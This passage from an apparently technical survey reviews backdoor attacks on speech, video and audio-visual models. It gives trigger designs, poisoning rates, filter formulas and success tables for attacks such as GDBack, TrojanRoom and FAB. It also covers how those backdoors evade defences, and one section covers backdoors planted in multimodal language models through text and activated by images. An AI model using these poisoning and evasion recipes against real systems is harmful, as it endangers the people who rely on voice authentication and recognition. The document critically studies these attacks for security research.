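The attacker first needs the impulse response, and measuring it would mean playing test tones in the victim's room. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the reverberation time, which is how long the sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, from the room's volume $V$, its total surface area $A$, the speed of sound $c$ and the average share of sound $\alpha$ that the surfaces absorb:

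$$RT_{60} = \frac{24 \ln(10)\, V}{-c A \ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The first test room measured 6.0 by 5.5 by 2.6 metres. This formula would give a reverberation time of about 0.31 seconds if the room's surfaces absorbed 30% of the sound, and about 0.49 seconds if they absorbed 20%, so a wrong guess about the carpet or ceiling can change the estimate considerably. A generative network takes the reverberation time, the room's dimensions and the positions of the attacker and device, and produces many plausible impulse responses. The attacker uses these to make the poisoned examples, so that the model doesn't depend on a single echo pattern.

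Two more precautions keep ordinary users from setting off the backdoor. The attacker adds echoes recorded in other rooms to the clean training clips, so that echo alone does not predict the target label. The attacker also poisons only one source class, such as their own voice or a word outside the command list. The backdoor should then activate only when that voice or word is heard with the echo of the trigger room.

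In five rooms, TrojanRoom succeeded between 93% and 98.5% of the time on command recognition and between 97% and 100% on speaker recognition. These tests used a loudspeaker in place of a talking attacker. Impulse responses from random rooms worked poorly as triggers, which suggests that the models learned something about the particular room.

The attack is of little use against command recognition, because someone in the room can already say "off" and the backdoor only lets them use a more innocent-sounding word. It is more useful against speaker recognition, where the attacker can pass as someone else by speaking normally, without playing a recording that a replay detector could catch. However, the attacker's voice must be in the training data, and the room must not change much between poisoning and use.

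### GDBack: delaying one band of frequencies

Any sound is a sum of sine waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in its cycle at a given moment). Two attacks before GDBack hid their triggers in the phase by overwriting it. PhaseBack, the phase-injection attack in Wen and colleagues' survey, sets the phase of a few low frequencies to a fixed value. StealthPhase replaces the phase of the higher frequencies with that of a reference recording. Both give every poisoned clip the same phase at the chosen frequencies, so they resemble additive triggers. GDBack instead shifts the phase of every clip by the same amount, so the result still depends on the original speech.

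It does this with an all-pass filter, which lets every frequency through at its original strength. One section of the filter is

$$A(z) = \frac{r^2 - a z^{-1} + z^{-2}}{1 - a z^{-1} + r^2 z^{-2}}, \qquad a = 2r\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_c}{f_s}\right)$$

Here $z^{-1}$ is a delay of one sample, $f_s$ is the sampling rate, $f_c$ is the centre frequency of the affected band, and the pole radius $r$, between 0 and 1, controls how narrow that band is. The numerator has the same coefficients as the denominator in reverse order, so the two have equal magnitude at every frequency. Their ratio therefore has a magnitude of 1, and the filter changes only the phase.

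The effect is easier to picture as a delay. If the filter shifts the phase at frequency $\omega$ by $\phi(\omega)$, its group delay is

$$\tau(\omega) = -\frac{d\phi(\omega)}{d\omega}$$

This is the time by which the filter holds back a narrow band of sound around that frequency. For one section it peaks near $f_c$ at about

$$\tau_{max} \approx \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

samples. With $r = 0.9$, that is $1.9/0.1 = 19$ samples, or 1.2 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. Xiong and colleagues run the speech through ten identical sections centred on 4 kHz, which brings the peak to about 190 samples, or 12 milliseconds. At 3.5 kHz the total delay is only about 2.7 milliseconds, and at 1 kHz about 0.15. The filter thus makes a band around 4 kHz arrive slightly late and leaves most of the speech almost untouched.

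This also suggests how a model that receives no phase information can detect a phase trigger. The filter preserves the magnitude of each frequency over the whole recording, but a spectrogram shows magnitudes frame by frame. With frames starting every 10 milliseconds, a delay of 12 milliseconds moves the energy near 4 kHz about one column to the right. The model may learn to detect this band's lag behind the others.

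#### Six settings and two earlier attacks

Xiong and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and used the same filter throughout. They took 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, mostly people reading aloud, and 251 from VoxCeleb1, recorded in interviews and other media. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector use spectral features, while RawNet3 takes the raw waveform. The last column gives clean accuracy after the GDBack attack, with the unattacked model's accuracy in brackets. The three columns before it give attack success rates.

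| Dataset and network | GDBack | PhaseBack | StealthPhase | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 99.70% | 99.12% | 73.87% | 98.89% (98.35%) |
| LibriSpeech, x-vector | 98.71% | 96.75% | 87.71% | 99.56% (99.60%) |
| LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 94.89% | 91.33% | 77.32% | 99.33% (99.09%) |
| VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 94.66% | 95.13% | 59.42% | 74.24% (75.09%) |
| VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 97.82% | 95.83% | 62.49% | 78.27% (76.73%) |
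| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 96.24% | 65.34% | 95.73% | 81.36% (80.42%) |
| Mean | 97.00% | 90.58% | 76.09% | |

GDBack is the most consistent of the three, but most of its lead over PhaseBack comes from one setting, RawNet3 on VoxCeleb1. In the other five settings, GDBack averaged 97.2% and PhaseBack 95.6%. Attacks that change the speech more audibly did better in the same tests, with PBSM averaging 99.9% and Speed Master 97.9%. GDBack's advantage over them is that it changes the sound less.

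#### What activates the backdoor

Xiong and colleagues split triggered recordings into phase and magnitude and tested each separately on a backdoored ECAPA-TDNN to find which part of the change activated the backdoor. The model classified 99.8% of inputs with the triggered phase as the target speaker, compared with 0.3% of those with only the triggered magnitude and 0.2% of clean recordings. Undoing the phase shift with an inverse filter reduced the rate to 0.1%.

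These results tie the backdoor to the phase shift, but they don't show whether the network responds to the phase itself or to the displaced energy in its spectrogram. If the split covers a whole recording, an all-pass filter leaves the magnitude unchanged, so the magnitude-only version is almost the clean recording and the phase-only version is almost the triggered one.

Xiong and colleagues also tested mismatched filters, keeping the backdoored model fixed and changing the filter only when the trigger was used. Moving the filter's centre from 4 kHz to 3.5 or 4.5 kHz cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 0.9% and 1.5%, respectively. The delay falls to half its peak within about 270 Hz of the centre, so a filter centred 500 Hz away delays a largely different band. They also varied the pole radius and the number of sections separately. The table orders both sets of results by peak delay,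 calculated from the filter's formula.

| Filter at use | Peak delay in samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$, 10 sections | 33 | 0.0% |
| $r = 0.9$, 2 sections | 38 | 0.6% |
| $r = 0.7$, 10 sections | 58 | 1.9% |
| $r = 0.9$, 4 sections | 76 | 16.6% |
| $r = 0.8$, 10 sections | 91 | 39.2% |
| $r = 0.9$, 6 sections | 114 | 67.9% |
| $r = 0.85$, 10 sections | 124 | 85.3% |
| $r = 0.9$, 8 sections | 152 | 94.4% |
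| $r = 0.9$, 10 sections (as in training) | 190 | 98.7% |
| $r = 0.95$, 10 sections | 390 | 99.7% |
| $r = 0.98$, 10 sections | 990 | 95.7% |

Attack success rises with the peak delay up to the training value, whichever setting produces the delay. This supports the idea that the model responds to a delayed band around 4 kHz, with a threshold delay of roughly 100 samples. The slight drop beyond the training value may occur because a larger $r$ makes the peak narrower as well as taller.

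#### Through the air and against defences

For the physical test, a phone played 200 triggered recordings for each model in an ordinary room, and a computer one metre away recorded them. The attack success rate was 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN and 99.0% on x-vector, close to the digital results, but on RawNet3 it fell from 96.0% to 78.0%. A loudspeaker and a room alter the phase of all speech, and RawNet3 may be more sensitive to this because it takes the raw waveform as input.

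Simulated echoes and noise reduced ordinary recognition accuracy more than they reduced the backdoor's success rate. With a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds, clean accuracy on ECAPA-TDNN dropped to 40.2%, while the attack still succeeded 82.0% of the time. With music only 5 decibels quieter than the speech, clean accuracy was 28.7% and the attack success rate was 97.0%. When clean accuracy is this low, the model might also identify many untriggered recordings as the target speaker, and the success rate alone cannot rule that out.

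The same doubt applies to one of the defences, which removes all frequencies above 3.4 kHz and so should remove most of the delayed band. On ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector, the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time, but clean accuracy fell below 14%. On RawNet3, clean accuracy stayed at 94.1% and the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the backdoor clearly survived there. Perhaps the weaker delays below 3.4 kHz were enough for that network. Small random phase changes and random all-pass filters hardly affected clean accuracy or attack success on any model.

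Attempts to find or remove the backdoor in ECAPA-TDNN also failed. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each possible target and flags any target whose trigger is abnormal. It gave the real target an anomaly score of 1.71, below its threshold of 2. Further training on 5% of the clean data for 50 epochs barely weakened the attack. Pruning, which removes neurons that are rarely active on clean recordings, weakened the attack only when clean accuracy also fell.

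### How well hidden are these triggers?

Three groups tested how PBSM sounds, and their results are hard to reconcile.

| Test | Clean speech | PBSM | Another attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: ten listeners, share judged natural | 100% | 98% | JingleBack, 0% |
| Yao and colleagues: ten listeners, score from 0 to 5 | 4.12 | 3.72 | VSVC, 3.94 |
| Xiong and colleagues: automatic quality score (UTMOS) | 4.08 | 1.29 | GDBack, 4.03 |

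The altered speech seems almost perfectly natural in the first test, somewhat worse than clean speech in the second, and very poor in the third. Cai and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both raised the pitch by five semitones, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the gap. But the first test used one-second commands and the third used longer sentences, which give listeners more time to notice an unnatural voice. Listeners were also asked different questions, and someone can find a single high-pitched word natural enough but still rate its quality as low.

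Listening tests are the most direct check on whether people would notice an attack, but these were small. Each of Cai and colleagues' ten listeners judged five clips per attack, so the difference between PBSM's 98% and the 100% for clean speech is one judgement in fifty. JingleBack's 0% also depends on what listeners were asked. In its own study, listeners recognised the word in up to 89% of clips, which shows that the speech stayed intelligible but not that it sounded normal. Cai and colleagues used the style that made the most effective attack, and they acknowledge that other styles might sound better.

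Automatic quality scores come from networks trained to predict listeners' ratings. These networks make it easy to rate a thousand recordings and score every attack the same way, but they may miss or exaggerate kinds of damage that were rare in their training data. This limits the evidence that GDBack's triggered speech sounds normal, which consists of three such scores and a transcription test. The Whisper model made errors on 6.73% of words in triggered speech, compared with 6.48% in clean speech. Xiong and colleagues report no test with human listeners, so it is unknown whether people can hear a 12-millisecond lag around 4 kHz.

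Chen and colleagues used a different measure, mel cepstral distortion, the distance between the spectral features of a poisoned clip and its original. The room trigger had the lowest distortion on commands, at 5.7 decibels, compared with 7.2 for an ultrasonic tone. Since nobody can hear the tone, the measure evidently doesn't reflect what listeners notice.

Looking at spectrograms catches some triggers that listening misses. Cai and colleagues' listeners judged every ultrasonic clip natural, but the tone shows up in a spectrogram as a bright mark far above the speech. GDBack is harder to spot this way, because a spectrogram shows magnitudes and the small displacement around 4 kHz is easy to overlook. Cai and colleagues say PBSM passes this inspection, while Xiong and colleagues find its changes relatively visible. Both groups compare a few examples with the clean originals, which someone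 auditing a dataset would not have. Plotting the group delay might expose GDBack, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that defenders look for anomalies there.

None of these tests takes the labels into account. GDBack assigns 5% of all recordings to one of 251 speakers. If each speaker originally had an equal share, the target's share rises from 0.4% of the data to more than 5%. About 93% of the recordings under that name are then of other people. Counting the recordings per speaker would reveal the excess without anyone having to listen to them.

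## How do the attacks work on video, and on sound and picture together?

A video is a sequence of still images, so an attacker can put any trigger that works on an image into its frames. A static trigger, such as a white square that stays in one corner, looks the same in each frame that contains it. A dynamic trigger changes from frame to frame, for example when the square moves. Either kind can appear in every frame or only a few.

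A trigger on only a few frames is harder to notice, but it may not reach the model, because video models don't process every frame. If a model takes every ninth frame of a 288-frame clip, it receives 32 frames, and a trigger on a single frame has a one-in-nine chance of being among them. A trigger on nine consecutive frames always reaches the model, but in only one of the 32 frames. Sampling can also distort a trigger that varies over time. A flicker that repeats every nine frames would be constant across the sampled frames, much as a 21 kHz tone turns into a 5 kHz one at a low sampling rate. Many models also crop the frames, which can remove a square trigger in the corner.

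### Triggers in the picture

Early results suggested that image backdoors work badly on video. In *Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), an existing clean-label image attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time on UCF-101, a dataset of human actions. The paper instead proposes a universal adversarial trigger, a computed pattern that can be used on any video, much like FlowMur's trigger for speech.

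Hammoud and colleagues found that simple image triggers work very well on video, probably in large part because they also changed the labels. They poisoned 10% of the videos, put the trigger in all 32 frames that the model used, and fine-tuned I3D, a video network. They tried static and dynamic versions of five triggers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with the static version first.

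| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.63 / 99.97 | 98.89 / 99.54 | 99.09 / 99.74 |
| Faint image or noise blended in | 99.26 / 99.44 | 86.73 / 95.95 | 97.54 / 95.79 |
| Wave pattern | 99.97 / 100.00 | 99.80 / 100.00 | 99.87 / 100.00 |
| Slight warping | 99.84 / 99.79 | 99.61 / 99.80 | 99.09 / 99.61 |
| Altered spatial frequencies | 99.34 / 99.34 | 97.52 / 98.69 | 97.86 / 95.27 |

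Hammoud and colleagues conclude that dynamic triggers almost always improve both attack success and clean accuracy. Their results support this only for attack success, which rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons and fell in three. Clean accuracy rose in five and fell in eight. The largest gain in attack success, on HMDB-51, may not come from movement, because the static trigger blended in an image while the dynamic trigger blended in fresh noise for each frame.

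Lag, motion blur and compression errors, which viewers often see in ordinary video, also worked as triggers, succeeding between 97.2% and 99.9% of the time on the three datasets. Clean accuracy hardly changed with motion blur as the trigger, although real videos also contain some blur. Either strong blur was rare in the test videos or the model learned to recognise the artificial blur.

Hammoud and colleagues tested the effect of frame sampling by training models with the trigger on 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of frames, then varying the number of triggered frames at test time. Training with a single triggered frame worked best overall. A model that responds to one such frame will probably respond to several, but a model that has only seen the trigger in every frame may not react to it in one. An attacker who ran the training also knows how the system samples and crops videos. Unless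 the system requires longer videos, the attacker can submit one of exactly the right length and frame size, so that sampling and cropping remove nothing.

Other triggers exist only as a change over time. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds such a trigger by converting the video into another mathematical form, altering it there and converting it back. If that form describes the video by its frequencies, for example, a small change to one frequency spreads thinly across all the frames. The paper reports that the trigger is imperceptible and works on two action datasets and on Greek sign language.

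*A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (2022) attacks face login with a colour-based trigger. Its target is the rebroadcast detector, which checks whether the camera is filming a live face or a video of one on a screen. The attack leaves the labels correct and poisons outliers, unusual videos that make the network rely on the trigger. The same idea underlies poisoning speech clips that are hard for a proxy model to classify. The attacker uses a weak trigger in the training videos, to avoid notice, and a stronger one against the finished model. The paper suggests that an attacker could produce the colour change with lighting, but leaves this to future work.

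PALETTE, another attack on video models, uses colour offsets that resemble natural light as its trigger. If a lamp produced the trigger, the attacker would not know which part of the colour sequence would appear in the model's first frame. PALETTE includes a rolling operation to make the backdoor work despite such timing differences. For example, if the trigger repeated a sequence of four tints, an attacker could make poisoned examples starting with each tint, so that the model learns to respond wherever the sequence starts.

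### Early and late fusion

There is much less evidence on models that use sound and picture together than on speech models. It comes mainly from two groups, one working on actions and the other on speech with lip movements. Both added their triggers to existing recordings, so their results don't show which triggers would still work if recorded with a real camera and microphone.

Hammoud and colleagues compared two ways of combining sound and picture. Let $h_v$ and $h_a$ be the features that a video network and an audio network extract from the same clip. Early fusion joins the two sets of features and gives them to one classifier $C$:

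$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; C_k([h_v, h_a])$$

In late fusion, each network scores every class $k$ separately. The system then combines the scores, for instance by adding them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; (z_{v,k} + z_{a,k})$$

The experiments used Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos whose actions a model can recognise partly from sound. Hammoud and colleagues first attacked the audio network alone. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time with a quiet 800 Hz tone as the trigger, and 96.0% of the time with noise between 5 and 6 kHz. Clean accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% with the tone and 47.6% with the noise. Both triggers use frequencies that people can hear and ordinary devices record, so the claim that nobody would notice them depends on their low volume. Hammoud and colleagues support this claim mainly by comparing spectrograms.

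They then combined backdoored and clean networks. The table gives the range of attack success rates across their two sound triggers and eight picture triggers.

| Poisoned part | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 71.0–77.9% | 92.2–93.7% |
| Picture only | 63.4–75.1% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Both | 99.3–100% | 99.8–100% |

With late fusion, a clean network's scores can outweigh a backdoored network's. Suppose the backdoored audio network scores the target 6 points above the true action, and the clean video network scores the true action 8 points above the target. The true action wins by 2. If the video network scores the true action only 4 points above the target, the target wins by 2. When both networks are backdoored, both score the target above the true action.

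With early fusion, the classifier learns how much weight to give each feature. If its training data includes the poisoned examples, the picture trigger appears with all kinds of sounds, but always with the target label. The sound in these examples doesn't predict the label, so the classifier can learn to give the trigger more weight than the sound. This probably explains why one poisoned part was nearly enough.

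Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion as a defence for a developer who outsources the most expensive network and trains the others in-house. It gave only limited protection here, as the attack still succeeded at least 63% of the time. Its accuracy on clean data was also lower, at 80.3%, compared with 84.7% for early fusion and 81.4% for the video network alone. Adding the networks' scores can give too much influence to one that is confident but often wrong. This may explain both the lower accuracy and why sound triggers did slightly better than most picture triggers under late fusion.

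### Choosing which examples to poison

In *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, Han, Wu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor by poisoning a few dozen examples rather than a tenth of the dataset. They chose both which examples to poison and which part of each would carry the trigger. Their method uses a backdoor gradient-based score (BAGS). Wen and colleagues group it with attacks that fine-tune the victim model, although its attacker only supplies poisoned data.

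The attacker first trains a surrogate model. For each candidate poisoned example, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the surrogate's parameters, which shows how that example would change the model in one training step. They then find the average direction $A$ of these gradients over all the candidates. The basic score is the length of $g$ in that direction:

$$\chi = \frac{g \cdot A}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

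A gradient of length 10 therefore scores 8.7 at 30 degrees to the average direction but only 1.7 at 80 degrees, where most of its effect on the model does not help the backdoor.

A large gradient can still mislead the attacker. In question answering, an example with a trigger only in the image has a wrong label and therefore a large gradient, but the model hardly learns that trigger. Han and colleagues correct for this by running trial attacks on each part of the input separately. If $S_i$ is the success rate with only part $i$ poisoned, its weight in the final score is

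$$w_i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

The search starts with a random set of poisoned examples, replaces the lowest-scoring ones with new random ones, and repeats this ten times. In one version, Co-attack, every poisoned example carries all the triggers. In the other, Mix-attack, each example carries whichever combination of triggers scores highest.

The attacker computes the score from the surrogate's gradients and doesn't need the victim's. In Han and colleagues' white-box setting, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training settings and copies them. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only the task. Either way, the attacker needs much of the training data. The main experiments gave the attacker all of it, and others gave a fifth. Scoring takes fairly little compute because it works early in training. For the speech model, the search took 14.8 hours on six graphics cards,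 compared with 177.4 hours for an older selection method.

#### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about an image. The triggers were a blue square in the image and the word "Consider" at the start of the question, and the target answer was "wallet". With 0.006% of 443,000 examples poisoned, or about 27, Co-attack raised the success rate on one model from 88.2% to 94.4%. (The abstract claims over 96% at 0.005%, a rate that the results tables do not include.)

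On this model, the search reduced the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed by only a handful, since random selection reached 92.6% with about 29 examples and 97.9% with about 31. The victim's architecture mattered far more. On two of the five models, randomly chosen examples had no effect at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but succeeded more than 99% of the time at 0.1%.

Nearly all of the attack's success came from the trigger in the question. When Han and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, the blue square alone worked on only one model, about half the time. When they trained that model on both triggers together, the square alone never activated the backdoor.

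#### Speech with lip movements

Audio-visual speech recognition uses the speaker's lip movements to help transcribe speech, especially in noise. Han and colleagues attacked one such model, which joins sound and picture features before transcribing, on a dataset of 45,839 training clips. The picture trigger was a white square, five pixels wide, in the corner of the area around the lips. The sound trigger was a voice saying "Hi, Siri" over the first second. Either trigger was meant to make the transcript begin with "Consider", and an attack counted as successful if that word appeared in the output.

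The table shows success rates with randomly chosen examples. Each test used the same triggers as the training.

| Poisoning rate | Sound only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (23 clips) | 57.85% | 88.17% | 91.22% |
| 0.1% | 94.55% | 94.64% | 93.16% |
| 0.2% | 95.38% | 94.36% | 93.90% |
| 0.5% | 94.18% | 95.84% | 95.84% |

Speech recognisers normally rely more on sound than on lips, but at the lowest rate the picture trigger was much easier to plant. Han and colleagues warn that the input most useful for the task may not be the most useful for a backdoor. The result depends on the triggers they chose, since sound and picture contributed about equally when they shrank the square to a single pixel.

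They also conclude that poisoning both parts can weaken an attack. In this table, the attack loses at most about 1.5 points. Their test on tweets about natural disasters gives better evidence. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time with a trigger in the image alone and 88.1% of the time with triggers in both image and text.

A model trained on both triggers together may also stop responding to either one alone. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the picture trigger alone still succeeded 73.5% of the time. At 0.5%, the picture trigger alone succeeded 0.65% of the time and the sound trigger alone 6.5%, while the two together succeeded 95.8% of the time. Han and colleagues attribute the decline to one part suppressing the other. A simpler explanation is that, with more poisoned examples, the model learned to require both triggers. That would make accidental activation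 rarer, but the attacker would have to control both the picture and the sound.

Mix-attack avoids this by giving some examples only one trigger. At 0.1%, its success rate with the sound trigger alone was 90.4%, against 36.7% for random selection from the same combinations. Co-attack improved much less on random selection. At 0.05%, its success rate was 93.3%, against 88.2% for random selection in one table and 91.2% in another that seems to describe the same set-up.

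Mix-attack lost its advantage for the sound trigger when the attacker had only a fifth of the data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the sound trigger then succeeded 43.2% of the time with random selection and 5.6% with Mix-attack. Han and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate models selecting more examples with only the picture trigger. An attacker who wants to use sound alone might therefore do better with random selection.

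### Planting a backdoor through text and activating it through images

In all of these attacks, the trigger is in a type of input that the attacker poisoned. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that this isn't always necessary in large language models that also accept images. They fine-tuned 13 models on poisoned text only, then activated the backdoors with images while the text contained no trigger.

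This is possible because, in many such models, an encoder and a connector turn an image into lists of numbers of the same kind as those that represent words, and the language model processes both in one sequence. If an altered image produces numbers close enough to those of the text trigger, the backdoor may activate as if the trigger word were present.

The results varied widely with the model and the trigger. In one Gemma model with a backdoor that made it refuse requests, a blank black image produced refusals 5% of the time. After Wang and colleagues inserted the trigger's representation into the image's features, the refusal rate was 100%. With a different text trigger in the same model, the rate rose only from 3.5% to 6.5%. In a Llama model that keeps image and text features more separate, the rate hardly changed with any of the refusal backdoors.

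Finding an actual image with this effect is harder than changing the features directly. In a test, Wang and colleagues' method found suitable images for five of eight backdoored models, and for two of those five it succeeded with only 4% of the pictures they tried. The attacker must also know the text trigger and all of the model's weights. This second step is much like making an adversarial example, except that the search can target a weakness someone has already planted.

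Wang and colleagues name sound as another possible input but tested only text and images, and the earlier attacks on multimodal language models they discuss also involve images and text. Audio-language models often pass sound through an encoder and a connector in a similar way, so a suitable recording might trigger a backdoor planted through text. This would need separate tests, because an audio encoder may not be able to produce the numbers that represent a given word.

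## What does control over training add?

Attacks that manipulate the training process often succeed more than other backdoor attacks, according to Wen and colleagues. They add that such attacks are hard to carry out against black-box models and may take more training. Putting the two optimisation problems side by side shows what the attacker might gain. In a poison-only attack, the attacker prepares the examples $(x', y')$ in advance, and the victim's training then solves

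$$\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{D_{clean}} L(f(x;\theta), y) + \sum_{D_{poisoned}} L(f(x';\theta), y') \right]$$

An attacker who runs the training can instead solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta} \left[ \sum_{D_{clean}} L(f(x;\theta), y) + \lambda \sum_{D_{target}} \sum_{\tau} L(f(\text{Add}(x,\delta,\tau);\theta), y') + \mu\, M(\theta, \delta) \right]$$

Here $D_{target}$ contains the clips that will carry the trigger, and $\text{Add}(x,\delta,\tau)$ places the trigger $\delta$ in clip $x$ at time $\tau$. Training now also adjusts the trigger. The factor $\lambda$ again lets a few poisoned examples count as many, and $M$, with weight $\mu$, stands for any further aim the attacker wants to add. The attacker can also solve several such problems in turn, starting each from the weights the last one produced.

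A trainable $\delta$ lets the trigger and the model adapt to each other. An attacker who only supplies data can roughly approximate this by computing triggers on a surrogate model, and can roughly approximate a larger $\lambda$ by uploading duplicates of the poisoned examples. Such an attacker has no obvious substitute for $M$, which can express aims that labels can't, or for control over the order of training, which lets an attacker prepare the model before planting the backdoor.

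### Training the trigger with the model

PIBA, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), makes the trigger part of the training problem. Because the best trigger and the best weights depend on each other, joint optimisation improves both a little at a time. In outline, each step places the current trigger at random times in a batch of clips, computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and moves the weights and the trigger in the directions that lower it:

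$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta_\delta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta}$$

where $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\delta$ set the step sizes. A trigger that works only at the start of a clip keeps producing high losses when it lands elsewhere, so training favours sounds that work wherever they fall.

A simplified example shows the benefit of adjusting both the trigger and the model. Suppose the trigger $\delta$ raises the score for "off" by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the direction in which the model is most sensitive. A trigger at 60 degrees to $w$ raises the score only half as much as an equally loud one that points along $w$. Ordinary poisoning can only turn $w$ towards the trigger, which may change the model's scores on clean clips that also depend on $w$. Joint training also turns the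 trigger towards $w$, so the model has to change less.

Shi and colleagues also made the trigger imitate environmental sounds. One way to do this is to let $M$ be the distance between the trigger and a recording of such a sound. *You Are the Trigger* describes their triggers as lasting less than a second, resembling birdsong or footsteps, and being highly successful on speech commands and speaker recognition.

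An attacker can make a trigger work at any position without controlling training. FlowMur, the attack by Lan and colleagues, also optimises its trigger over random positions, but it does this on a surrogate model and then only poisons data. A network that averages its features over the whole clip may also respond to a trigger at any position, even if the poisoned examples all had it in the same place. Joint optimisation mainly adds a close fit between the trigger and the victim model, whereas FlowMur relies on the surrogate resembling the victim.

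Preprocessing can remove artificial triggers, so the opportunistic attack by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) uses audible background noise from daily life. Wen and colleagues credit its "dual-adaptive" augmentation with making the poisoning more efficient. This augmentation could mean mixing the noise into speech at many volumes and moments, since an attacker who waits for a sound to occur can't choose its volume or timing. But an attacker could make such copies in advance and upload them without controlling training, so the attack is weak evidence that such control helps.

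### Balancing two tasks

Xiao and colleagues use certain phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, as the trigger. A sentence that contains them activates the backdoor, so nobody has to alter the recording. The clean and poisoned parts of the loss probably conflict more than they would if the trigger were a click, because the model also needs the phonemes to recognise words.

Their attack treats ordinary classification and the backdoor as two tasks and balances them with multiple gradient descent. In the standard form of this method, $g_c$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. At each step, the method finds the shortest mixture of the two:

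$$d = \alpha\, g_c + (1-\alpha)\, g_b, \qquad \alpha = \arg\min_{0 \le a \le 1} \lVert a\, g_c + (1-a)\, g_b \rVert$$

It then moves the weights a small distance against $d$. Unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step lowers both losses.

For example, take a model with two parameters, a clean gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a backdoor gradient of $(-6, 8)$. Their sum is $(-5, 8)$, and a step in the opposite direction raises the clean loss because the larger backdoor gradient outweighs the clean one. Multiple gradient descent instead gives the clean gradient a weight of $\alpha \approx 0.94$, which produces a mixture of about $(0.57, 0.50)$. A step opposite to this mixture lowers both losses at the same rate. A data supplier can't imitate this by uploading more or fewer poisoned clips, because the right mixture changes from step to step.

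### FAB's extra aim

The attack by Yun and colleagues on public speech models, FAB, depends on an aim that labels can't express. The attacker doesn't know what the model will later do, so the loss acts on its internal features:

$$L_{FAB} = \kappa \left( 1 - \frac{\hat{o} \cdot v}{\lVert \hat{o} \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} \right) + L_{benign}$$

Here $\hat{o}$ stands for the features of a triggered clip, and $v$, a vector of ones, is the uninformative pattern the trigger should produce. The bracketed term is the cosine distance between $\hat{o}$ and $v$, which is zero when they point in the same direction. Yun and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1,000.

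The second term keeps the model useful on clean speech by continuing its original training, in which it predicts which sound cluster each hidden frame belongs to. The original clusters are private, so Yun and colleagues made substitutes by running speech through the public model and grouping its last-layer features. An attacker who knew the original clusters and had the original training data did only slightly better. Yun and colleagues retrained the model for one pass through about 115 hours of other speech, with 32 clean clips and their triggered copies in each batch. The transcription error rate under attack fell from 98.4% to 81.6% with half as much speech, and to 25.4% with a quarter.

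The choice of layer mattered even more. Developers often combine features from all layers, so spoiling only the last one leaves useful features in the others. With the trigger present, speaker identification was still 74.3% accurate when Yun and colleagues targeted the last layer of HuBERT, but only 0.7% accurate when they targeted the fourth of its twelve transformer layers. The table shows results for five of the nine tasks, with the fourth layer as the target and a siren as the trigger.

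| Task and measure | Clean model, siren | Backdoored model, no siren | Backdoored model, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Command recognition, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognition of the speaker's intent, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |

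The siren alone does little harm to the clean model, so most of the damage comes from the backdoor. The attack also somewhat reduced the accuracy of speaker identification without the siren, which was 81.9% before the attack. With a barking dog as the trigger, this accuracy fell further, to 70.2%.

Yun and colleagues also played the speech and the siren from separate loudspeakers, each a metre from the microphone. The backdoored model's word error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for the clean model. In another test, where the trigger was a beep followed by a bark, the full sequence gave an error rate of 81.9% and the reverse order gave 12.5%. An attacker can therefore make accidental activation less likely by using a more specific trigger.

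The backdoor has to survive the victim's later training. It survived the usual fine-tuning for transcription, which used 10 hours of labelled speech. But when the victim used at least 80 hours and trained for about 12.8 times as long, the error rate under attack fell below 20%. Few developers would do this with a model they chose to save data and computing power. Doubling the attacker's own data made the attack somewhat stronger again when the victim had up to 60 hours of speech, but it weakened when the victim had more.

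Yun and colleagues compared FAB with an adapted version of POR, an attack on text models that also pushes triggered inputs towards fixed features. POR's transcription error rate was 14.2% without the trigger and 59.4% with it, compared with 11.4% and 98.4% for FAB. Both attackers control the training, so the comparison shows how much the design of the loss matters, but not whether controlling the training works better than poisoning the data.

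### Attacks with little or no poisoned data

An attacker who can alter a model may not need to retrain it. TrojanModel adds a small network that carries the backdoor and leaves the victim model's weights alone. Its trigger is a piece of background music. Schematically, the combined system computes

$$f'(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

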